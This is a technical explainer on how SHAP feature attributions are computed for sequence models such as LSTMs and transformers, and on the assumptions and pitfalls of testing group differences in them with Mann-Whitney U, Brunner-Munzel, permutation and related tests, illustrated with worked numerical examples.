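# Testing whether SHAP feature attributions differ between groups of samples

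## SHAP values and how they are computed for a sequence model

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by splitting its difference from a baseline prediction into one contribution per input feature. Each contribution is the feature's SHAP value, or attribution, for that sample. Researchers who compute SHAP values for many samples often find that the model relies on some feature more in one group than in another, for instance more in patients who died than in patients who survived. To check whether the difference is real or whether two arbitrary halves of the same data would have differed as much, many compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not truly differ. A 2026 study of toxin contamination in shellfish computed p-values for group differences in the SHAP values of an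 LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences.

Such a p-value applies to the numbers the researcher put into the test. SHAP values depend on several settings in their calculation, and a sequence model adds a few more.

### The Shapley formula

The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees choose to work that day. Write $D$ for the set of all players, $S$ for a coalition (any subset of them) and $v(S)$ for what that coalition earns. Player $i$ then receives

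$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the amount player $i$ adds by joining coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the players can join where exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all orders.

In a model, the players are the features. The value $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ keep the sample's values and the others, the absent features, take replacement values. For example, suppose the model is $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$, the sample is (1, 1) and the replacement values are (0, 0). The output is 0 with both features absent, 2 with only $x_1$ present, 0 with only $x_2$ present, and 3 with both present. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output by 2, and $x_2$ then raises it by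 1. If $x_2$ is added first, the output doesn't change, and $x_1$ then raises it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The contribution of the term $2x_1$ goes entirely to $x_1$, and the two features share the contribution of the product term equally.

The two attributions add up to 3, the prediction minus the baseline of 0. A sample's SHAP values always add up to its prediction minus the baseline prediction, a property called efficiency. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, calls this property local accuracy, and writers on gradient methods call it completeness. The paper also proves that only Shapley values combine it with missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that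 a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the same uniqueness result.

Efficiency also holds for averages, so if two groups share a baseline, the differences between their mean SHAP values, added over all features, equal the difference between their mean predictions. The uniqueness result, however, determines the attributions only for a given $v(S)$, which depends on what replaces an absent feature.

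### Background data, marginal and conditional SHAP

Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the researcher supplies background data, a set of reference samples from which absent features take their values. In the example, the background was the single sample (0, 0). Changing it to (1, 0) changes the attributions for the same model and sample from 2.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1. The first feature now has the same value in the sample and the background, so adding it does not change the output. The baseline rises from 0 to 2, so the attributions add up to 1 instead of 3.

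No single background is obviously neutral. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a feature for gender and a background of all zeros. Being male receives an attribution of zero when men are coded as 0 and −10 when they are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. Using the average sample as the background removes this discrepancy, but that sample represents a person who is half male and half female. The common remedy is to use many background samples and average the resulting attributions. In the example with a prediction of 3, averaging over the backgrounds (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives attributions of 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to the prediction minus the average baseline of 1.

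That average is marginal SHAP, which draws the values of absent features from the background regardless of the values of the present features. Conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given the present features. The two agree when features are independent but can differ greatly when they are not. Suppose that $f = 2x_1$, that $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, and that half the background samples are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). For the sample (1, 1), marginal SHAP assigns 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.5 to each, because $x_2$ determines $x_1$ and therefore predicts the output equally well.

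Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values, such as (1, 0), that never occur in the data. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) weighs this drawback against the heavier computation that conditional SHAP requires. Conditional SHAP also spreads credit to features that the model does not use, so a group difference in a conditional SHAP value may concern a feature that the model ignores. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), marginal values overemphasise the algebra of the model relative to the statistics of the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then proposed the marginal version as an approximation because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Much of the software in use computes the marginal version.

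For a linear model the marginal version has a simple form, $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$: the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's intercept as the baseline here; for the values to add up, the baseline has to be the average prediction.)

### Local and global attributions

The SHAP values of a single sample are a local attribution. A global attribution summarises local ones over many samples, usually as the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature. Beeswarm plots, which are common in applied papers, show both. They draw one dot per sample and rank the features by mean absolute value (Basu, 2025, *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP*).

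Taking absolute values before averaging can change the result considerably. A feature that raises half the predictions by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5 has a mean signed SHAP value of zero but a mean absolute value of 0.5. When comparing groups, signed values show whether the feature pushes predictions higher in one group than in the other, while absolute values show whether it moves them further from the baseline in either direction. A claim that the model relies on a feature more in one group usually refers to absolute values, though the test supporting it may have used signed values.

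### From a list of features to a grid

The input to a sequence model is an ordered series of steps, each with a value for every feature. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the steps one at a time and carries a hidden state, a summary of the steps so far, from each step to the next. A transformer processes the steps together and uses attention weights to set how much each step influences the others. For both models, a sample is a grid of features by time steps, and its SHAP attribution is a grid of the same shape.

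Ordinary SHAP software can miss most of the grid of features and time steps. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) points out that an explainer which perturbs only the current step leaves the hidden state unchanged and so attributes nothing to earlier steps. Treating every cell of the grid as a player solves this but takes far too much computation. With $D$ features and $L$ steps, each cell's Shapley value is a sum of $2^{DL-1}$ terms. For 42 features and three steps, a small problem by current standards, that is about $4 \times 10^{37}$ terms per cell. Researchers therefore use gradients, group cells into larger players, or use models trained to handle missing inputs.

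**Gradients.** The method of integrated gradients starts from one reference input and moves in a straight line to the sample. Along the way it averages the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, and multiplies that average by the distance the input has travelled. Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, repeats this for references $x'$ drawn from the background data:

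$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a random point between 0 and 1 on the line. In practice a computer draws pairs of $x'$ and $\alpha$ and averages the results. For $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ with background (0, 0), the gradients along the line are $2 + \alpha$ and $\alpha$. Their averages are 2.5 and 0.5, the same as before.

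Expected gradients does not always agree with the discrete Shapley formula. It computes the Aumann-Shapley value, a relative of the Shapley value from the economics of cost-sharing, as *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) notes. For $f = x_1^2x_2$ with the same sample and background, the discrete formula gives 0.5 to each feature, while expected gradients gives two thirds to the first and one third to the second. Both results add up to 1. With a finite number of random draws, however, the expected gradients sum is only approximately right. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which calls the method Gradient SHAP, states completeness only under exact integration.

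DeepSHAP also works inside the network. It extends DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares the network's output for a sample with its output for a reference and passes the difference back through the layers to the inputs. Lundberg and Lee describe the result as an approximation because the rules for passing differences back replace the network's nonlinear parts with linear ones. *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification*, an example in the SHAP documentation, applies DeepSHAP to film reviews of up to 80 words, with 100 training reviews as background. Each explanation in this example takes 200 runs of the network.

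The alternative is to treat each block of the grid as a single player and switch the whole block on or off. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, evaluates the model on a sample of coalitions and estimates the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, and most of the sequence methods build on it.

TimeSHAP applies it to the rows of the grid (one feature over all steps), the columns (one step with all its features) or selected cells. It replaces absent blocks with each feature's average in the training data, and the attributions add up to the model's score minus its score on those averages. To keep long histories manageable, TimeSHAP groups the longest stretch of old steps whose joint attribution falls below a threshold into one player. Bento and colleagues tried it on a network that detects bank account takeovers.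 They could shorten flagged sequences to a tenth of their length. The latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, and the earlier history accounted for the rest.

Old steps can be important, as Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues point out in *WindowSHAP*, because an anomaly may occur in the middle of a recording. Their method cuts each feature's series into time windows, computes one Shapley value per window and divides it equally among the window's steps, which preserves efficiency. The windows may have a fixed length, slide along the series, or split further wherever an attribution is large. On series of 120 hourly steps, merging ten steps at a time cut computing time by 80% compared with Kernel SHAP. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments and also divides each segment's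 value by its length to preserve the sum. The choice of segments can change the values, as can the choice of background.

Blocks can also follow the structure of the data. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) group features that depend on one another, then cut each group's series where its distribution shifts, so each player is a group of features over an interval. *ShaTS* (2025) instead treats the whole window of each sensor or actuator as one player, so 44 sensors and actuators require 44 values regardless of the window's length.

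Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, train a transformer called SHAPformer on inputs with some groups of features masked out. To explain a forecast, they block attention to the absent groups, so they need no replacement values and can evaluate every coalition of groups exactly. Explaining a forecast of electricity demand took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard sampling algorithm on an ordinary transformer. Because SHAPformer has learned to predict from whichever features are present, its attributions are closer to conditional than to marginal SHAP. It ranked past demand first, while the sampling algorithm gave more weight to the hour and the day of the week. The forecast errors of the two transformers differed by about 1%, but they are separate models, so some of this disagreement may come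 from the models rather than the explanation methods.

*Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (Cheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained to output estimated Shapley values alongside its prediction. The raw estimates may not sum to the total that the efficiency property requires, so a final step spreads the difference equally over all cells of the grid. Because this step forces the total to be correct, a correct total is little evidence that the individual cells' values are right.

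### A worked case: the LSTM in ML-IAM

*ML-IAM v1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete set-up that a group comparison might start from. Integrated assessment models simulate the economy, energy use and climate policy together to project emissions, and a single run can take hours. ML-IAM imitates 15 families of these models in about a second or less per scenario. Its LSTM predicts six kinds of primary energy and three greenhouse gases from 42 numerical inputs, including population, GDP and the carbon price. It reads three time steps, the current one and the two before it, usually five years apart.

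To explain the LSTM, Shin and colleagues drew 500 windows at random from a subset of the test data and another 200 from the same subset as background. They computed expected gradients with 400 random draws per window, which gives each output one attribution for every window, input and time step. They summed each input's attributions over the three steps in a window, leaving one signed number per window and input, and ranked the inputs by the mean absolute value of those sums. The carbon price ranked first for carbon dioxide, and high prices pushed predicted emissions down. Shin and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and note that the values can vary with the choice of background.

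Only the continuous inputs receive attributions. Each window keeps its own region and model family while the other inputs take background values, so the baseline differs between regions. Part of the gap between two regions' predictions therefore comes from their baselines, and tests on the SHAP values cannot detect that part. The differing baselines also mean that the differences in mean SHAP values no longer add up to the difference in mean predictions.

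### Adding up over time

A group comparison usually needs one number per sample and feature, so someone has to collapse the time axis. Suppose that a feature contributes +0.4, −0.3 and 0 at the three steps of a window. The signed total is 0.1. The total of the absolute values is 0.7. Set this window beside another, with contributions of +0.2, 0 and 0:

| How the three steps become one number | Window A: +0.4, −0.3, 0 | Window B: +0.2, 0, 0 |
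|---|---|---|
| Signed total | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total of absolute values | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Last step only | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one group consisted of windows like A and the other of windows like B. A test on signed totals would find larger values in group B, a test on absolute totals would find larger values in group A, and a test on the last step would find no difference. All three results would be correct, and a paper could report any of them as showing whether the model relies on the feature more in one group than in the other.

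The signed total measures the feature's net contribution over the whole window, and it is the only one of the three that preserves efficiency. However, large positive and negative contributions at different steps can cancel out. The absolute total avoids this cancellation, but its size depends on how finely the method divides time. In a model that just adds up its cells, a single window over all three steps of A would receive 0.1, or 0.033 per step after an equal split. The absolute total would then be 0.1, compared with 0.7 when the steps are treated separately. Keeping only the last step, as Basu does with a network that reads 64 steps of smartphone sensor data, discards the contributions of the other 63.

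Shin and colleagues rank by the absolute value of the sum, which is a different quantity from the sum of the absolute values. Window A has a value of 0.1 in their ranking.

Summing the SHAP values of a feature's cells also gives a different quantity from TimeSHAP's row-level value, which treats the whole row as one player, even when both are computed exactly. Suppose a model multiplies three cells, two from feature A at successive steps and one from feature B. Every cell is 1 and the background is all zeros. Treating each cell as a player gives each one 1/3, so A's total is 2/3, whereas treating each feature as a player gives A and B 1/2 each.

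Some researchers average SHAP values over several windows from the same source. *Prediction of Technical State of Mechanical Systems* does this for engines and notes that the averages no longer break down an engine's predicted probability of failure. They still add up to the engine's average prediction over its windows minus the baseline, but this describes a period of time rather than a single prediction.

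All of this assumes that a position in the grid means the same thing in every sample. In the film-review example, the first position holds whatever word comes first in each review, so its meaning varies. SHAP's documentation warns against summarising attributions by position in that case and suggests grouping them by word. ML-IAM's inputs meet the assumption because each one, such as the carbon price, is the same variable in every window. For each combination of input and output, a test on its LSTM would receive up to 500 signed totals to divide between the groups.

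## The Mann-Whitney U test: what it computes and assumes

The Mann-Whitney U test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares two lists of numbers, such as one feature's signed SHAP totals in two groups of samples. Frank Wilcoxon proposed an equivalent test in 1945, and Mann and Whitney worked out its theory in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger* (1947). The test uses only the order of the numbers, so they need not follow a normal distribution, and a single extreme SHAP value cannot dominate the result.

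### Counting pairs

Suppose a feature has SHAP values of 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.31 in group A and −0.10, −0.02, 0.08 and 0.15 in group B. Matching every value in A with every value in B gives 16 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the value from A is larger, with each tie counting as half. The value 0.05 exceeds two values in B, 0.12 exceeds three, and 0.20 and 0.31 each exceed all four, so U = 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13.

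Software usually computes U from ranks. When all eight values are in order, those in A have ranks 3, 5, 7 and 8, which add up to 23. If A had the four lowest values, its ranks would add up to 10. U is the difference, 13. In general, for $m$ values in A with rank sum $R_A$,

$$U = R_A - \frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

Counting the pairs that B wins gives 3 instead, and some programs report that number.

With $n$ values in B there are $mn$ pairs, and U divided by $mn$ estimates the probability of superiority:

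$$\theta = P(A > B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(A = B)$$

The quantity $\theta$ is the chance that a random member of group A exceeds a random member of group B, counting ties as half. Here the estimate is 13/16, or 0.81. Some papers report the same information on another scale. *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test* (Karch, 2021) describes two: the odds $\theta/(1-\theta)$, here 4.3, and Cliff's delta, which is group A's share of the pairs minus group B's, here 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62.

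The estimate also equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. Here the score is the SHAP value, and every sample above a threshold is assigned to A. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up by 1/4 when the threshold passes a member of A and right by 1/4 when it passes a member of B. Each step to the right adds a column under the curve whose height is the share of A above that member of B. In the example, the heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, and their average is again 0.81.

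### From U to a p-value

If both groups come from the same distribution, all 70 ways of dividing the eight values into two groups of four are equally likely. Seven of them give a U of 13 or more, and another seven give a U of 3 or less, which is just as extreme in the other direction. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 14/70 = 0.20.

Of the 70 ways to divide eight samples into two groups of four, only one gives a U of 16 and only one gives a U of 0. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/70, about 0.03, however far apart the groups are. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* warns that the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 with seven or fewer samples in total.

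Mann and Whitney counted the divisions with a recurrence. The largest of all the values belongs either to A, where it wins $n$ pairs, or to B, where A wins none of its pairs. Removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. They tabulated the results up to eight against eight, where the distribution of U is already almost normal. For larger groups, software compares U with a normal distribution that has the mean and variance U would have under the null hypothesis:

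$$E(U) = \frac{mn}{2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(U) = \frac{mn(m+n+1)}{12}$$

In the example, U has a mean of 8 and a variance of 12 under the null hypothesis. A U of 13 is therefore 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p-value of 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual half-unit correction for approximating whole numbers with a smooth curve.

The variance formula also shows how strongly the p-value depends on sample size. If ML-IAM's 500 windows were independent and split into two equal groups, an estimated probability of superiority just above 0.55 would give a p-value below 0.05. If a paper reports only the p-value, readers cannot tell such a small difference from a large one.

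### Ties

SHAP values can tie, most often at zero. If a feature records a rare event and the background contains no such event, the feature gets a SHAP value of exactly zero in every sample without one. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy, which reduces the variance of U to

$$\frac{mn}{12}\left[(m+n+1) - \sum_k \frac{t_k^3 - t_k}{(m+n)(m+n-1)}\right]$$

where $t_k$ is the number of samples that share the $k$-th tied value. With 50 samples in each group and 60 zeros among the 100 values, the correction lowers the variance by 22%. Leaving it out would make the p-value too large.

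*Assumptions and testing* (2015) describes a 1999 comparison of 11 statistics packages that did not all give the same result for the same data, mainly because of how they handled ties. In the example data, 19 of 24 values were identical, and the post argues that a rank-based test isn't very attractive for such data.

### The assumptions and the null hypothesis

The p-value calculation assumes that observations within each group are independent, that the two groups are independent of each other, and that both groups have the same distribution under the null hypothesis. Violating the first assumption can change the p-value substantially. Overlapping time windows, for instance, could produce nearly duplicate values. If every value in the example appeared twice, the estimated probability of superiority would still be 0.81, but the p-value would fall from 0.20 to about 0.04.

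Statisticians disagree about how to state the null hypothesis. Mann and Whitney tested whether two distributions are identical. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that this is too broad and that the test is about whether $\theta = 0.5$. His simulation drew 1,000 values each from two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Over 10,000 repetitions the estimate of $\theta$ averaged 0.50, even though the distributions differ. David van Dantzig had proved in 1951 that with enough data the test detects any departure of $\theta$ from 0.5, and that at small significance levels it reliably detects nothing else. *Detection coherence of tests* (2026) calls cases where the distributions differ but $\theta$ is 0.5 the test's blind spot.

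Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test*, take a more permissive view, in which the same p-value can serve several combinations of hypotheses and assumptions, which they call perspectives. Karch sets out three:

| Null hypothesis | What it requires besides independence |
|---|---|
| The distributions are identical | Nothing |
| The medians are equal | If the medians are equal, the distributions are identical |
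| The probability of superiority is 0.5 | If it is 0.5, the distributions are identical |

Van Dantzig's result shows what the test can detect, but the ordinary p-value is still not valid for the hypothesis that $\theta = 0.5$, because its variance formula assumes identical distributions. Grendár therefore derives a different variance. With the ordinary formula, a small p-value is evidence that the two distributions of SHAP values differ in some way. Concluding that one group tends to have higher values requires the further assumption in the last row. A large p-value is not evidence that the distributions are the same.

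### Why it is not a test of medians

*Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* and many other guides describe the U test as a comparison of medians, which is correct if one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. The medians, the means and every percentile then differ by the size of the shift. If the shapes differ, the test can find a difference between groups whose medians are equal.

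Suppose that 60% of the SHAP values in each group are zero, and that the rest are positive in group A and negative in group B. Both medians are zero. A random member of A is positive with probability 0.4 and then exceeds any member of B. With probability 0.6 it is zero, in which case it exceeds the 40% of B that is negative and ties with the rest. The probability of superiority is

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.82$$

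With 50 samples in each group in exactly these proportions, the p-value is below one in a billion. The feature does push predictions higher in group A, although the two medians would seem to contradict the p-value if a paper reported them together.

Karch shows that using the test to compare medians can produce false positives. He drew one group evenly from 0 to 1. He drew half of the other group from 0 to 0.5 and half from 0.5 to 1.5, so both medians were 0.5. As sample size grew, the share of tests that wrongly reported different medians approached 100%. This happened because the probability that a member of the second group exceeds one of the first is 0.56, and the test can detect that this differs from 0.5 when the sample is large enough.

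### Unequal spread and the Brunner-Munzel test

Groups often differ in the spread of their SHAP values. In a linear model, if a feature varies twice as much in one group, its SHAP values do too. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* notes that differences in means or medians usually come with differences in spread.

To see why this affects the error rate, consider the variance of the estimate $\hat\theta = U/mn$ when the distributions may differ. For large samples and no ties, it is approximately

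$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}[F_B(A)]}{m} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}[F_A(B)]}{n}$$

where $F_B(A)$ is the share of group B's distribution that lies below a random member of A, and $F_A(B)$ is the reverse. If the distributions are identical, each share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12, which leads back to the ordinary formula. If B is much wider than A, a member of B lies either above or below almost all of A. Its share is then close to 0 or 1, and the variance of that share approaches 1/4. Members of A all have shares near 0.5, with almost no variance.

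In Grendár's simulation the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0155, while the ordinary formula gives 0.0129. A U test with a nominal error rate of 5% would therefore give a significant result about 10% of the time, even though $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Unequal group sizes can make the problem worse or reverse it. Karch simulated two normally distributed groups with the same mean but variances of 1 and 4, one group twice as large as the other. The error rate stayed at about 9% as the samples grew. This is the rate when the smaller group has the larger variance, although Karch's text describes the opposite arrangement, for which the formula above gives about 3%. Comparing a few rare events with many ordinary samples therefore risks false positives if the rare events have more variable SHAP values.

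The Brunner-Munzel test estimates the variance from the data instead of assuming identical distributions. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, likens its relation to the U test to that of Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, to Student's t-test, which doesn't. For each observation, the researcher counts the members of the other group that lie below it, then computes the sample variance of these counts in each group, $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$. The test statistic is

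$$W = \frac{\hat\theta - 0.5}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{s_A^2}{mn^2} + \frac{s_B^2}{m^2n}$$

In the example, the counts are 2, 3, 4 and 4 for group A and 0, 0, 1 and 2 for group B. Both variances are 0.92, so $s$ is 0.17 and $W$ is 1.85. Comparing $W$ with a t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.11.

That p-value is unreliable with so few samples. In Oku's simulations of small groups, the test found differences too often, and he suggests considering a permutation version when either group has fewer than about ten members. This version computes $W$ for every division of the data into two groups. In the example, 10 of the 70 divisions give a value at least as extreme as 1.85, so p is 0.14. This is lower than the U test's 0.20 because some divisions with the same U have a larger estimated variance and so a smaller $W$.

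With larger groups, the correction has little downside. In Karch's simulations, the error rate of the Brunner-Munzel test never exceeded 6%, while that of the U test ranged from 3% to 10% even in the largest samples. When the distributions had the same shape, the two tests' chances of detecting a real difference differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The U test did better mainly with skewed data, by up to 10 points. Karch recommends the Brunner-Munzel test as the default, and the case for it is strong with SHAP values because their spread often differs between groups.

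The Brunner-Munzel test becomes inaccurate at strict significance levels such as 0.005, which matters when researchers test many features. A newer alternative, the C² test, uses an unbiased estimate of the variance. According to Oku, it remains accurate at that level but needs at least 15 observations in each group.

### Signed and absolute values

Rank tests give the same result after any transformation that preserves order, such as multiplying all SHAP values by ten. Taking absolute values can change the order when some values are negative. In the example, the values in B become 0.10, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.15, U falls from 13 to 12, and the exact p-value rises from 0.20 to 0.34.

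The change can be much larger. In the counterexample with 60% zeros, suppose the positive values in A and the negative values in B have the same sizes. The absolute values then have identical distributions, and the probability of superiority drops from 0.82 to 0.5. For Grendár's two normal distributions, the probability that a random value from the wide distribution exceeds one from the narrow distribution rises from 0.5 with signed values to 0.98 with absolute values. Testing absolute values therefore lets the U test detect a difference in spread around zero that it can miss with signed values.

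Taking absolute values also makes the result depend on the background data, which determine where zero is. In a linear model, changing the background shifts all SHAP values of a feature by the same amount, so the order of the signed values and their U stay the same. But if the shift lowers every value in the example by 0.15, the absolute values become 0.10, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.16 in A and 0.25, 0.17, 0.07 and 0 in B. U for the absolute values is now 6 out of 16, so B rather than A appears to have the larger attributions. A researcher who tests absolute values therefore needs to justify the choice of background as well as the test.

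### Choosing a test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks for any difference between the distributions of two independent groups. At every threshold, it compares the share of each group at or below that threshold, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. It can detect a difference in spread that leaves $\theta$ at 0.5, but a significant result does not show which group tends to have higher values.

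A permutation test can use any statistic, which it recomputes for every possible reassignment of samples to the two groups, or for a random selection when there are too many. The difference in mean SHAP values is a natural choice when the claim concerns mean predictions. If the groups share a baseline, efficiency implies that these differences, summed over all features, equal the difference in mean predictions. The test still assumes that the two distributions are identical under the null hypothesis. Dividing the statistic by an estimate of its standard error, as the Brunner-Munzel test does, makes the permutation test valid in large samples without that assumption.

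For the eight SHAP values in the example, the exact versions of these tests give the following results:

| Question about the two groups | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Does one tend to have higher values, if the distributions are otherwise alike? | Mann-Whitney U | 0.20 |
| Does one tend to have higher values, if their spreads may differ? | Brunner-Munzel, permutation version | 0.14 |
| Do the means differ? | Permutation of the difference in means | 0.14 |
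| Do the distributions differ in any way? | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.77 |

Running all four and reporting the smallest p-value would raise the error rate, so the researcher has to choose the question first.

None of these tests suits paired values, such as the SHAP values of the same samples under two models. The usual choice is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference within each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) points out that if the differences are asymmetric, the test may easily indicate an effect when the mean difference is zero, and that a larger sample does not fix this.

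For three or more independent groups, the Kruskal-Wallis test ranks all values together and checks whether the groups' mean ranks differ by more than expected by chance. It has the same limitations as the U test. *Statistics decrypted* advises against it when the groups differ in spread, and *Detection coherence of tests* shows that it too cannot detect certain differences. A significant result indicates only that some difference exists among the groups. Dunn's test then compares each pair of groups by their mean ranks, using the same joint ranking, and researchers usually adjust its p-values for the number of pairs.

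Separate U tests for each pair of groups can give results that no single ranking of the groups agrees with. Oku gives three groups with values (1, 6, 8), (2, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 7). The second group has the higher value in five of its nine pairings with the first, as does the third against the second and the first against the third. In the joint ordering each group has a mean rank of 5, so the Kruskal-Wallis and Dunn tests find no difference. Mean ranks cannot form such a cycle, but they depend on which groups are in the analysis, so adding or removing a group can change the result of Dunn's test for the other two.

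## The case for testing SHAP values directly

The U test assumes independent observations, and SHAP values from one model may not be independent, because the same network produced them all with the same background data after learning its parameters from many subjects at once. The argument for testing them anyway is that the trained model can be regarded as a measuring instrument that existed before the study began. A thermometer that reads half a degree too high can still give independent readings for different patients, and on this view a trained model can likewise give independent SHAP values for different subjects.

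### The argument from a fixed model

The argument appears outright in a paper on cancer prognosis by van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*. Once training is over, the SHAP value of feature $h$ for subject $i$ depends only on that subject's own data $x_i$:

$$\phi_{ih} = g_h(x_i)$$

The function $g_h$ contains the model, the background data and the SHAP method, which are the same for every test subject. If the subjects are independent draws from a population, their SHAP values are also independent draws, so ordinary statistical tests apply. A global attribution is a single number per feature, so it does not provide a sample to test.

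The argument still holds when the SHAP algorithm uses random sampling. If the algorithm makes new random draws for each subject, the added noise is independent between subjects. If it reuses the same draws for every subject, those draws become part of $g_h$.

The argument applies only to subjects the model was not trained on. A large network can memorise which of its training patients died, and a pure-noise feature may then have higher SHAP values in those patients. The memorised pattern is unrelated to who dies among new patients. *Dual-Tracer Imaging and Deep Learning for Real-Time Prediction of Lymph Node Metastasis*, which describes a combined LSTM and transformer for video from thyroid cancer surgery, computes SHAP values only for held-out patients.

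That study used ten-fold cross-validation, so the SHAP values for each tenth of the patients came from a model trained on the other nine tenths. The fixed-model argument then holds within each fold but not for the pooled values, because these come from ten different models, and each patient's data helped train the models used to compute SHAP values for patients in the other folds. A similar, smaller problem arises if the background data include test subjects, as in ML-IAM, because one subject's data can then affect another's SHAP values. Explaining one final model on a separate test set, with background data from the training set, avoids both problems.

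The conclusion applies to the trained model being tested. Van de Wiel and colleagues note that the tests leave out the uncertainty of the trained model itself, which is harder to estimate and requires methods specific to the type of model. For some purposes, that uncertainty is not needed. For example, a hospital about to use a particular model needs to know how that model treats its patients, not how a retrained version might treat them.

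SHAP values can also reveal differences that a test on the feature itself would miss. Suppose a model predicts contamination when the water is either very cold or very warm, and contaminated samples come equally from both extremes. A contaminated sample is warmer than a clean one about half the time, so a U test on temperature finds no difference. The SHAP values of temperature are high at both extremes, so a U test on them finds a clear difference.

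### Allowing for the other features

Van de Wiel and colleagues use the term marginal inference for relating one feature's SHAP values to the outcome without regard to the other features. They consider it trivial because standard tests are sufficient. For example, a U test can compare the feature's SHAP values between patients who relapsed and patients who did not. The weakness of marginal inference is that features are often correlated, so a feature that adds little of its own may differ between the groups because it is correlated with one that matters.

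They therefore propose two tests of a feature's global importance that allow for the other features. Both have the null hypothesis

$$H_0:\; Y \perp \Phi_h \mid \Phi_{-h}$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\Phi_h$ is the feature's SHAP value for a random test subject, and $\Phi_{-h}$ is what the other features contribute to the same prediction. Under this hypothesis, someone who already knows the contribution of the other features learns nothing more about the outcome from $\Phi_h$.

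The likelihood-ratio test regresses the test subjects' outcomes on their SHAP values. For a yes-or-no outcome, the regression could be

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \alpha + \beta_h\phi_h + \sum_{k\neq h}\beta_k\phi_k$$

The researcher fits the regression once with $\phi_h$ and once without, then compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution. A linear regression is reasonable because the SHAP values already include the model's nonlinear effects and interactions, and they add up to the prediction. The test requires a model trained by maximising likelihood and SHAP values on the scale where the regression is linear, such as log-odds rather than probabilities.

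The matching test doesn't have these requirements. It pairs or groups subjects whose other features have nearly the same total contribution, then shuffles outcomes within each pair or group. Suppose there are six pairs in which one patient relapsed and the other did not, and the feature's SHAP value is higher for the relapsed patient in every pair. Only 2 of the 64 ways to assign the outcomes within pairs give such a one-sided result, so the p-value is 0.03. The test works for any model but usually has less power. Matching on the total also controls for the other features less strictly than entering each SHAP value separately, since two patients can have the same total from different features.

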